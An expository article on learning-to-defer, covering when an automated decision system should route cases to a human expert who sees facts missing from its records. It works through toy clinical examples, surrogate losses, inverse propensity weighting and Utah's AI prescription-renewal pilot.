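# When an AI System Should Defer to a Human Who Has Information It Lacks

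## The choice between a human and an algorithm, with a worked case

In deferral, an automated system decides some cases itself and leaves the rest to a person. Researchers study it mostly for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to give a patient a drug or release a defendant on bail. Choosing which cases to hand over is harder when the person can see facts that are not in the system's data, because the system must choose without the facts that might make handing over a case worthwhile.

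A pilot programme in Utah shows the difficulty in an ordinary setting. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines and charges $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The AI may extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The pilot is designed so that the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and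 that the company expected to automate fully soon. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

The information such a system has depends partly on which records it can read. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record, which lists the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, with a full health record, which may also hold recent blood tests, new diagnoses and a doctor's notes. Some information is in neither record. A clinician in the room can watch how a patient behaves and form an overall impression, and the memorandum acknowledges that a text exchange with an AI does not directly reproduce this. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while Doctronic cannot. Nonalgorithmic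 quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on the consequence: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

That is true of any single patient. But a system can still hand a whole type of case over to doctors if facts it lacks tend to matter in those cases and doctors tend to notice them. That choice depends on numbers, and stating them requires a few terms.

### The terms

A patient arrives at the hospital short of breath. Her health record contains her age, oxygen level and blood test results. These recorded facts, written X, are all the information the algorithm has. The doctor at the bedside also notices that the veins in her neck stand out, a sign that her body is holding too much fluid, but this is not in her record. The decision is whether to give her a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. A router, a rule that uses only X, sends the case to the algorithm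 or the doctor, and whichever receives it makes the decision.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each case. In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit write a policy with deferral as a function from X to three outputs: treat (1), do not treat (0), or hand the case to the expert (⊥). Their notation conveniently combines the router and the algorithm into one rule, but it helps to separate the two when considering what information each needs.

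Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the diuretic and Y(0) without it, and higher values are better. We observe only one of them, because each patient either gets the drug or does not. The value of a policy is the average outcome when every patient gets the action the policy leads to, V(π) = E[Y(π)].

The excess fluid is an unobserved confounder, written U, because it is missing from the record and influenced both what the doctor did and how the patient fared. The colour of her slippers is also missing from the record, but it isn't a confounder because it affects neither her treatment nor her recovery. In practice, confounders often come up in conversation. *The ACCE method*, a paper on estimating the bias that unmeasured facts cause, observes that the parts of a consultation that shape a provider's view of the severity of a patient's illness often never reach the chart.

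Finally, the propensity is the probability that the human took a given action in a given kind of case. It can be conditioned on X alone or on both X and U. If the two probabilities differ, the doctor was responding to something outside the record.

### The worked case

Gao and Yin, who developed an early method for deferral under hidden confounding, use a toy case that strips the problem down until the arithmetic is easy. The version here adapts theirs so that higher outcomes are better. Every patient has the same record. Half of them have the hidden condition U, which in the bedside story is excess fluid. The outcomes are:

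| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has U | 2 | 0 |
| Patient does not have U | 0 | 1 |

Treatment greatly helps patients who have the condition, but those who don't have it lose the modestly good outcome they would have had without treatment.

Since all the records are identical, an algorithm has no grounds for treating one patient differently from another. Treating everyone gives an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Treating no one gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Deciding by coin toss gives an average between the two. So the algorithm's best is 1, and more records of the same kind would not raise it. Someone who knew U would treat exactly the patients who have it and get ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

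The doctor sees the neck veins but can misread them. Let p be the probability that the doctor picks the better action, and suppose it is the same for patients with and without the condition. The doctor's average result is then

½ × p × 2 + ½ × p × 1 = 1.5p.

Handing over the case is better only if 1.5p is greater than 1, which means p must exceed 2/3. A doctor with p = 0.8 averages 1.2 and should get these patients. If p is 0.6, the average falls to 0.9 and the algorithm should keep them, even though the doctor does better than chance at spotting a condition the algorithm cannot detect.

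The propensities in this example are worth writing down. With p = 0.8, the doctor treats 80% of the patients who have U and 20% of those who do not. Averaged over both groups, the doctor treats half. Anyone looking at the records alone would therefore see a doctor treating identical patients half the time, apparently at random, when in fact the choices follow a real and useful clue. (Such records can also badly mislead anyone who tries to estimate the values above from them; here the values are simply given.)

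### Why relevant knowledge can be worth nothing

When p = 0.6, patients are better off if the doctor doesn't make the decision, even though the doctor knows something true and relevant. This is because a clue should change the action only if it is strong enough.

Suppose a particular patient has U with probability q. Treating her is worth 2q on average and leaving her alone is worth 1 − q, so treatment is the better choice whenever q is above 1/3. Based on the record, q is 1/2. If the 0.6 doctor examines her and would decline to treat, q falls to 0.4 by Bayes' rule. Treatment is still worth 0.8, against 0.6 for leaving her alone, so she should get the drug anyway. The doctor's opinion lowers q, but not below 1/3. If the 0.8 doctor would decline to treat, q falls to 0.2, and leaving her alone is worth 0.8, against 0.4 for treatment. This doctor declines in half of cases, so the gain of 0.4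 in those cases averages 0.2 per patient, which is the difference between 1.2 and 1.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove the general form of this result. They define boundary regret as the loss from sticking with the model's preferred action after learning the human's report, and show that the value of consulting the human equals the expected boundary regret. If nothing the human might report would change the best action, consulting them has no value for the decision, however much it improves the prediction. This value is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone combines the doctor's opinion with the record perfectly. Deferral can achieve less. With the 0.6 doctor, someone who combined them perfectly would still treat everyone and get 1, whereas a system that hands over the case gets 0.9.

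Shah and colleagues also tested how much the two kinds of value differ in practice, using a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists reading for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' readings improved the model's predictions considerably. When clearing a healthy patient and catching a sick one earned the same reward, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to have more decision value, in all 25 pairings. When clearing a healthy patient was worth five times as much as catching a sick one, the readings in 18 of the pairings had no estimated decision value in any case. Even among the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had none. The study treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth and estimated the updated beliefs statistically, so the exact percentages may not hold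 elsewhere, but the dependence on rewards will, because it follows from the arithmetic.

This is easy to reproduce in the toy case. Suppose that leaving alone a patient without the condition were worth 2 instead of 1. Treating everyone and treating no one would then both average 1, the doctor would average 2p, and the break-even skill would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. The doctor with a skill of 0.6 would average 1.2 with the same skill and the same patients, and so should make the decision.

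For the same reason, a single accuracy figure can leave out what matters. With the original outcomes, two doctors who are each right 75% of the time can get different results if they aren't equally good with both groups. One recognises every patient with excess fluid and half of those without it, and averages 1.25. The other recognises half of the patients with excess fluid and all of those without it, and averages 1. Only the first doctor does better than treating everyone.

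### The cost of handing a case over

A doctor's attention is scarce, so deferral has a price even when it improves the outcome. Call the cost of one deferred case c, in the same units as the outcomes. The doctor now has to satisfy 1.5p − c > 1, and the break-even skill becomes

p > (1 + c) / 1.5.

With c = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.67 to about 0.73. At c = 0.2 it reaches 0.8, and calling the doctor who averaged 1.2 brings no net gain. Once c reaches 0.5, even a doctor who never errs is not worth calling.

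*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) applies a similar penalty, c, to deferral in settings where decisions follow one another over time. The system defers when the algorithm's value is sufficiently likely to be lower than the expert's value minus c. Raising c makes deferral rarer and gives up some of the value it could have brought. The rule also sets a safety threshold on that probability, so it can respond to doubt about which of the two is better, whereas the toy case compares only averages.

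It is hard to put a number on c because it has to measure a doctor's time and a patient's wait on the same scale as the patient's health. Much of the argument in Utah is about this number and about how much a doctor reviewing a refill would really see. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, arguing that at every refill a clinician must reassess the patient for side effects and interactions and check whether the drug still works. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied, in effect, that many refills never get such a reassessment. Its memorandum describes covering clinicians who approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists who are allowed to issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. It also counts delay as a harm, because new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment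 and patients suffer when they go without their medicines.

The office is right that it matters who receives the case. A doctor who works through a queue with the same file as the AI cannot see U, can at best match the algorithm's result of 1, and leaves the system worse off by c. The company's figure of 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors would likewise be weak evidence about hidden facts if those doctors were reading the same file. But the argument from existing practice shows only that some human review is worthless, not that an examination would be. The memorandum itself accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's main business.

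One of its proposals would address part of the problem by requiring the system to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before renewing certain blood thinners. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The questions move facts from U to X, where a router can use them, but only facts that patients know and are willing to report.

### The general rule

The worked case has one kind of record. With several kinds, the router makes the same comparison for each: defer when the human's expected result in cases that look like this one, minus the cost, exceeds the algorithm's. In symbols, for a record x,

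E[Y(human) | X = x] − c > E[Y(algorithm) | X = x].

"Cases that look like this one" means cases with the same recorded facts, averaged over the values of U. Swollen veins aren't among those facts, so the router can't distinguish the breathless patients who have them from those who don't. If it assigns one kind of case to the algorithm, it assigns every patient of that kind, including some whom the doctor would have treated better.

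The rule can produce complementarity, which means that the human and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The toy case cannot show this, because all its patients have the same kind of record and so the rule sends them all to the doctor or all to the algorithm. A second, equally large group with a different record changes that. Everyone in this group gets 1 if treated and 0 if not, and the doctor again chooses correctly with probability 0.8. The algorithm treats them all and averages 1, while the doctor averages 0.8. Across both groups the algorithm alone averages 1, and so does the doctor alone (1.2 in the first group, 0.8 in the second). A router that sends the first group to the doctor and the second to the algorithm averages 1.1, before subtracting the cost of the doctor's time. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes the condition that makes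 this possible, which is that neither the human nor the algorithm decides better in every case.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property. A team has it if it outperforms both its members, even slightly, but a tie with the better one doesn't count. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that human-AI teams perform worse on average than the better of the two alone. By contrast, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found complementary performance in every teaming condition it tried, with 1,626 users on three tasks. People in those experiments saw the AI's advice before deciding, which isn't deferral, so neither result settles how well a router would do. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*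 (2026) takes from earlier work the sensible precaution of naming the concrete source of an expected gain before counting on it. In the worked case the source is the neck veins, so the gain depends on the doctor who receives the case being where they can see them.

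## How a system learns which cases to hand over

To apply the rule above, a router needs to know how well the human and the algorithm each perform on a given kind of record. The worked case gave both measures. A real system has to estimate them from past cases, although the oldest method uses only the algorithm's performance.

### Rejecting the cases a model is unsure about

The method comes from classification, where each case has one correct label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. In work from 1957 and 1970, Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes the penalty for declining as lower than the penalty for a mistake. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining. If a classifier gives its most probable label a probability of 0.7, the expected penalty for answering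 is 0.3, so it should decline if c is below 0.3. In general, it should answer only when its highest class probability is at least 1 − c.

A fixed penalty c for rejecting a case is reasonable if every rejection has the same consequences, but not if a person decides the rejected cases. The penalty then includes the person's mistakes, and people are better at some cases than at others. Suppose a classifier is 70% sure of its answer on two kinds of X-ray, and a radiologist gets 90% of the first kind right and 60% of the second. The first kind should go to the radiologist and the second should stay with the classifier, but under Chow's rule the classifier hands over both kinds or neither.

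### Comparing the two deciders

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, in which the system is trained to minimise a loss that takes the human's decisions into account. Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier as if there were no human, separately estimated the human's chance of being right, and gave each new case to whichever of the two had the better chance.

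With perfect estimates, nothing can beat that comparison. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if every mistake costs the same and consulting the human is free, the best system defers exactly when

P(M = L | X = x) ≥ max over labels y of P(L = y | X = x),

where L is the correct label and M is the human's answer. The left side is the human's chance of being right in cases with this record. The right side is the best chance any classifier could have, since a classifier can do no better than to name the most probable label. This is the general rule of the previous section with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

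The penalty for deferring can easily include the human's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty to a multiple of the human's error plus a fixed amount for the consultation. If the multiple is 1 and the fixed amount is 0.05, the system no longer defers on cases where a radiologist is right 74% of the time and the classifier is right 70% of the time.

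### Training the classifier and the router together

In practice, estimates are imperfect because data are limited, and a classifier trained on its own uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the human will decide. Mozannar and Sontag therefore trained the classifier and the router as one network.

Training aims to minimise the whole system's mistakes. The usual training methods can't minimise the number of mistakes directly, because it changes in jumps, and they need a quantity that changes smoothly to determine which small adjustments to the network help. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it perfectly, with no limit on the model, leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

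Mozannar and Sontag's network has one output for each label and one more for deferral (⊥). It turns them into probabilities q that sum to 1 and picks the option with the highest. For a past case with correct label L and human answer M, the loss is

loss = −log q(L) − 1[M = L] · log q(⊥).

The symbol 1[M = L] is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. Since −log q shrinks as q grows, the first term rewards the network for putting probability on the correct label, as in ordinary training. The second rewards it for putting probability on deferral, but only when the human was right. In those cases, raising one probability can leave less for the other, because all the probabilities sum to 1.

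Take a kind of X-ray that shows pneumonia 70% of the time and that a radiologist reads correctly 80% of the time. The average loss is

−0.7 log q(pneumonia) − 0.3 log q(no pneumonia) − 0.8 log q(⊥).

The three weights add up to 1.8, and the loss is lowest when each q equals its weight divided by that total. That gives 0.39 for pneumonia, 0.17 for no pneumonia and 0.44 for deferral, so the network defers to the radiologist. This agrees with the optimal rule, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the total would be 1.6 and the probabilities 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the network would answer "pneumonia" itself. The loss is consistent because dividing the weights by their total never changes which option has the highest value.

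Mozannar and Sontag tested the loss on small photographs from ten classes, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. It beat the separate-estimates recipe by about one percentage point on average. The advantage was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for the recipe. They also sampled answers from real annotators, who averaged 95.2% accuracy on the same kind of photograph. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% overall. It classified about half of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. The recipe classified 79% of the images itself and reached 95.1% overall, slightly below the annotators.

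Handing cases over can also change who is affected by mistakes. In another of their tests, on detecting abusive tweets, a simulated expert was right 90% of the time whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in African-American English, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates, compared with 0.03 for the expert. Combining the classifier and the expert under the separate-estimates recipe increased the gap to 0.449, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

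### Faults in these losses and proposed repairs

Consistency is a guarantee about models with no limit on what they can express, and all real models have limits. A loss that extends the approach of *Predict Responsibly* (2018) is not consistent in general, but it does have a guarantee for limited models. If some classifier and router that the system can express would make no mistakes, minimising the loss leads to a pair that makes almost none. This property is called realizable H-consistency, where H is the set of models the system can express. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is consistent, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that it and the losses that build on it lack this property even with a single expert. The paper also develops losses that have it. The 2018-style loss still did badly in Mozannar and Sontag's photograph test, where the system learned never to defer.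 During training, the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping every image looked better than deferring.

Another fault appears when the system can choose among several experts. The natural extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a deferral term for every expert who was right. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) attributes systematic underfitting to this sum. The classifier fails to learn patterns it could represent. With one expert, underfitting occurs only under extra assumptions, but with several the loss itself causes it.

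*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. If ten radiologists all read an X-ray correctly, the loss has eleven terms, only one of which concerns the label. The case then affects the network's outputs with eleven times the total weight of a case that all ten got wrong. A network that minimized the loss perfectly would still rank the options correctly. In the pneumonia example, ten radiologists who are each right 60% of the time bring the average total weight to 7, which leaves a probability of 0.10 for pneumonia and about 0.09 for each radiologist. The network should therefore still answer the case itself, but training has to find that solution while the cases that many experts get right dominate the updates.

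*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a loss called PiCCE as a repair. For each case, it rewards only one correct expert, the one the network already scores highest. Montreuil and colleagues object that this pushes down every other correct expert's score, so a small early lead can grow into a permanent one. In their test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist among the cases that several experts got right, while their own repair chose the specialist with probability 0.994. Their repair estimates the probabilities of the labels separately from the experts' accuracy, and it estimates each expert's chance of being right independently. The router then compares the best label with the best expert.

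On photographs with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped, a classifier working alone got about 91% right. The extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached 81.5% with eight experts and only 71.2% with thirty-two, so adding experts made the system worse than having none. PiCCE stayed near 86% and the separated loss near 92%. A 2025 loss by Mao and colleagues, which has formal consistency guarantees, had the lowest accuracy at 70.3%, and its classifier fell to the level of chance. With answers from real annotators, the separated loss reached 96.2% and the older one between 95.5% and 95.6%, both well above the 89% of the classifier alone. The fault is real, but the large drops in accuracy come from experts designed to be redundant.

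The separated loss is partly a return to Raghu and colleagues' method of estimating two chances and comparing them. When the classifier and the expert estimates use separate networks, training them one after the other gives the same optimum as training them together. In Montreuil and colleagues' tests on clothing images, the average accuracies differed by less than 0.001. However, the classifier's part of the loss no longer includes the human's strengths, so it cannot steer a weak classifier towards the cases that the human finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag had instead trained the network to ignore the correct label wherever the human was right. In 200 simulations with very simple models, this beat separate estimation by 6.4 points on average, but when they kept the label term at full weight, their method only matched separate estimation. The benefit of joint training therefore depends on how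 limited the classifier is.

### When private information causes no bias

Nothing described so far requires the human and the system to see the same facts. Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow the expert to have information that the system lacks, and their method works unchanged in that case.

Suppose that the radiologist also talks to each patient and hears about fevers and coughs that never reach the record. The hospital later establishes the correct diagnosis for everyone and finds that, for one kind of X-ray, the radiologist was right 80% of the time. That figure already reflects whatever the radiologist learned from the conversations, so the router can use it without knowing what anyone said. Because the correct diagnoses are recorded, the hospital can also work out how often a classifier would have been right, including in cases where it would have disagreed with the radiologist. Private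 information can make the radiologist's accuracy harder to predict from X, and the router may need more data to find the kinds of case in which that information matters. But it does not bias the comparison between the radiologist and the classifier, as long as the radiologist who receives future cases works under the same conditions.

This depends on having the correct answer for every case, whatever the human did. Many decisions leave no such record. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. In bail decisions, a court can observe a new arrest only if it released the defendant. In child protection, evidence of maltreatment may emerge only if someone investigates. The breathless patient's record likewise shows only one of her two potential outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call such data bandit feedback, after the slot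 machines known as one-armed bandits, because a player who pulls one arm doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

The doctor's performance is still easy to estimate. For each kind of patient, it is the average recorded outcome, which includes the benefit of every clue the doctor noticed. The algorithm's performance is hard to estimate because it would treat some patients the doctor left untreated and leave untreated some the doctor treated, and the records don't show what would have happened to those patients.

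### Estimating what the algorithm would have achieved

Missing outcomes can be filled in from similar patients, provided the comparison is fair. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, all complete in the sense that the doctors used nothing else:

| Group | Treated | Average outcome if treated | Average outcome if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 mild cases | 20 | 3 | 2 |

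Treatment improves the outcome by 1 in both severe and milder cases. But the 100 treated patients average 1.4 and the 100 untreated patients average 1.6, so treatment looks harmful if we compare only these averages. This happens because doctors mostly treated the severe cases, which do worse with or without the drug.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the propensity of the action they received. A treated severe patient had a propensity of 0.8 and so counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, while a treated mild patient had a propensity of 0.2 and counts 5 times. The 80 treated severe patients then count as 100, as do the 20 treated mild patients, so the estimate for treating everyone is (100 × 1 + 100 × 3) / 200 = 2. The same procedure gives 1 for treating no one, which recovers the true difference of 1.

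For any policy π, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here N is the number of past cases, aᵢ is the action the human took in case i, and Yᵢ is the outcome that followed. The numerator π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would take the same action, and e(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity. Cases in which the policy would never take the human's action get zero weight, and the remaining cases get more weight.

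The method depends on two conditions. First, doctors must sometimes have taken each action in each kind of case, because weighting cannot supply outcomes that never occurred. Even when an action was taken occasionally, a small propensity can make the estimate unstable. At a propensity of 0.02, one patient counts as fifty. Gao and colleagues capped the weights at 10 in their experiments, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Second, there must be no hidden confounding. Among patients with the same record, those who were treated and those who were not must be alike in how they would respond to either action. Gao and colleagues note that data alone generally cannot establish this and that it takes knowledge of the field.

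### Learning a policy and a router from past outcomes

Gao and colleagues put both halves of the comparison into one formula. Let d(x) be the probability that the router sends a case with record x to the human. Training looks for the router with the highest value of

Σ [ d(xᵢ)(Yᵢ − c) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · Yᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The first part is the human's recorded outcomes minus the cost of a human decision. These outcomes need no weights because they are the human's own results. The second part is the algorithm's weighted estimate. In the hospital example, the doctors averaged 0.8 in severe cases and 2.2 in mild ones, while an algorithm that treats everyone would get 1 and 3. The router would send no one to these doctors, even if their time were free.

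Gao and colleagues compared two ways of training. In the two-stage version, they learned the best policy first and then trained a router for it. In the joint version, they trained both at once so that the policy could specialise in the cases it would keep. To check the results, they needed to know the outcome of every possible action, which real decision records never show. So they used fully labelled datasets, treated choosing a label as the action, and told the system only whether the chosen label was correct.

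In a test using photographs and simulated humans, the joint version earned a total reward of 423, compared with 379 for the two-stage version, 376 for the algorithm alone and 341 for the humans alone. On another set of images, labelled by 18 crowd workers, the joint version only slightly outscored the two-stage version, 79.2 to 77.1, and both scored well above the algorithm's 66.5. Their lead over the algorithm shrank when the researchers gave the algorithm a larger network.

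The clearest picture of how cost affects deferral comes from a set of texts that five crowd workers had labelled. The figures are total rewards after subtracting the cost of human decisions:

| Cost per human decision | Humans alone | Algorithm alone | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
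| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

When human labour is free, the joint system does no better than the humans. At a cost of 0.3, it does about as well as the algorithm. It beats both only at costs between these. Its lead at 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of the humans' score, so the result at 0.1 is more convincing.

A further version, which also chose among the five workers, raised the zero-cost score to 270.4 and never used the least accurate worker, who was right 64% of the time. But always asking the best worker, who was right 93% of the time, would have scored higher. The costs in the table imply a test set of 300 texts, which would put that score at roughly 279.

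The propensities in all of these experiments were estimates, and errors in them distort the estimated outcomes. If the hospital's analyst put the propensity of treatment in mild cases at 0.4 instead of 0.2, each treated mild patient would count 2.5 times instead of 5, and the estimate for treating everyone would fall from 2 to 1.25. The November 2025 revision of *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* offers a method that is robust to errors in the models of human behaviour and rewards. Doubly robust estimation is the usual way to get this kind of protection. It first predicts every patient's outcome under each action, then uses the weights only to correct errors in those predictions. If the outcome model rightly predicts 3 for treated mild patients, the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 2 even with the wrong propensity. If the predictions are wrong but the propensities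 are right, the correction removes the prediction error on average.

In tests with simulated and real human responses, the revised method significantly outperformed humans and algorithms working alone. Its gains come from differences between how the human and the algorithm behave. Sending only a small fraction of cases to people was enough to improve results substantially.

A better model of the doctor's behaviour given X doesn't help if the doctor was responding to something outside X. Gao and colleagues did not give their experts private information, because it would break the assumption on which the weights depend. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, address the case where experts do have such information, and warn that unobserved confounding can make the results of human-AI collaboration biased and unreliable. In the bedside example, the propensity given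 X is ½ for the doctor with a skill of 0.8, so every patient gets a weight of two and the weighting changes nothing. Yet four in five of the treated patients have excess fluid, the condition the drug helps, whereas an algorithm that treated everyone would also give the drug to all the patients without it.

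## Two reasons a human can add value: a limited model and missing information

A doctor may get better results than an algorithm because the algorithm makes poor use of the patient's record, or because the doctor sees something not in the record. The general rule for deferral compares only average results, so it does not distinguish between these advantages. But a better algorithm can remove only the first advantage, so it helps to measure them separately.

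### Splitting the gain from deferral

Take all the cases with a given record x. Let A(x) be the average result of the algorithm's learned policy in these cases, H(x) the human's average result, and B(x) the best average that any policy could reach using X alone. The gain from deferring is H(x) − A(x) − c. Adding and subtracting B(x) gives

gain = [B(x) − A(x)] + [H(x) − B(x)] − c.

The model gap, B(x) − A(x), is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy that uses X alone. The information gap, H(x) − B(x), is how far the human's average result exceeds that best policy's. The gain is therefore the sum of the two gaps minus the cost of the human's time.

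The model gap is never negative. A policy that uses only X must give everyone with the same record the same action, or choose between actions with fixed odds. Its result is then an average of the actions' results, which cannot exceed the largest of them, B(x).

The same argument applies to a human who uses only X. Their decisions may vary from day to day, or even with the colour of a patient's slippers. If these influences are unrelated to which action is better, the result is again an average that cannot exceed B(x). The information gap can be positive only if the human responds to something outside the record that is relevant to the outcome.

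No human can do better than someone who knows U and always picks the better action, so the information gap is at most that person's result minus B(x). This difference is the value of knowing U. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get from using it optimally.

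In the worked case with p = 0.8, the algorithm's average of 1 is the best result achievable from X alone, so the model gap is 0. The doctor averages 1.2, so the information gap is 0.2. That gap could be at most 0.5, and the doctor's misreadings account for the 0.3 difference.

For the doctor with p = 0.6, the information gap is −0.1, even though this doctor also sees the neck veins. The gap measures results, so it depends on both what the human knows and how well they use it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* describes an existing general model of complementarity built on two similar ideas, differences in information and in capability. These ideas don't correspond exactly to the two gaps, because a human's capability also affects the information gap.

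To reach the ceiling, a human needs the AI's information, X, as well as their own, U. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. An AI and a doctor work from independent evidence, and each flags 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither the AI nor the doctor would treat anyone based on their own evidence alone. A doctor who receives a deferred case therefore needs to have the record and be able to use it.

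*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) reports simulations that support the same conclusion. The more features the human and the machine had in common, the more the best team assigned each case to one of them instead of blending their judgements. The simulations used linear models, so the results are only suggestive, but they imply that handing over whole cases works better with a doctor who knows the record well than with one who knows only what it omits.

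### When the model is too simple

A human can also add value without having any information the algorithm lacks. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and the record shows which type each patient is. Type 1 needs treatment and type 2 does not. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The algorithm's model class is so limited that it must choose the same action for every patient, while a human chooses correctly 80% of the time for both types.

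| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, treating everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Team that sends type 2 to the human | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Richer model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is model misspecification because the model class cannot express the best rule, even though that rule needs only X. For type 2, the model gap is 1 and the information gap is −0.2, so deferral gains 0.8 before costs. For type 1, the model gap is 0, so deferral would lose 0.2. The human and the model together score higher than either alone, but a richer model that can distinguish the types scores 1 without the human.

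The router can recognise type 2 patients when the policy cannot because real systems combine two limited models, and the pair can be more flexible than either. If the policy could recognise these patients itself, it could simply leave them untreated. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* illustrates this with customers who respond to a promotion and customers who do not, scattered so that no straight line separates them. The policy is limited to one straight line. The router uses a second line and sends the customers on one side of it to a human. The policy's line is then good enough for the rest.

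The model gap should shrink as the model gets larger. In Gao and colleagues' test on images labelled by crowd workers, increasing the number of hidden units in the policy's network from two to eight cut the jointly trained team's lead over the algorithm from 12.7 points of reward to 8.7. The advantage of joint over two-stage training fell from 2.1 points to 0.1.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues proved a related result for problems with two labels in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022). They measured the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination. Let d be the VC dimension of the classifier's class and r that of the router's. Even with the best choice of classes of these sizes, training the classifier without regard to the human adds between 1/(d + 1) and r/d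 to the system's error rate in the worst case. With r = 3, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.33 for d = 9, and 0.01 and 0.03 for d = 99.

So a flexible classifier has less need to specialise around the human's strengths, although the router must still account for them. Charusaie and colleagues caution that even with a very large class of classifiers, the lowest error may still require deferral, because the expert may have information that the system lacks.

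### Which cases should go to the human

Gao and Yin state the rule for an ideal router in their Theorem 3. With higher outcomes better, it sends a case to the human when

E[Y − c | X = x, human acts on x and U] > E[Y | X = x, algorithm acts on x].

On the left, the human's choice depends on both x and U, which varies as it does among patients with this record, while on the right the algorithm's choice depends only on x. This is the general rule from the worked case, with each decision-maker's information written out.

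To prove this, suppose the router sends cases with record x to the human with probability φ. The average result for those cases is φ times the left side plus (1 − φ) times the right side. This average is highest when all the weight is on the larger side, so φ should be 1 when the left side is larger and 0 when it is smaller.

Because the model gap is never negative, an information gap larger than c is enough to justify deferral, however good the algorithm is. Gao and Yin draw this implication for the case where the human's time is free, concluding that the router should always choose a human whose performance using U exceeds the best possible performance from X alone. An information gap larger than c is not necessary for deferral, though. In the example with two types, type 2 should go to a human whose information gap is negative.

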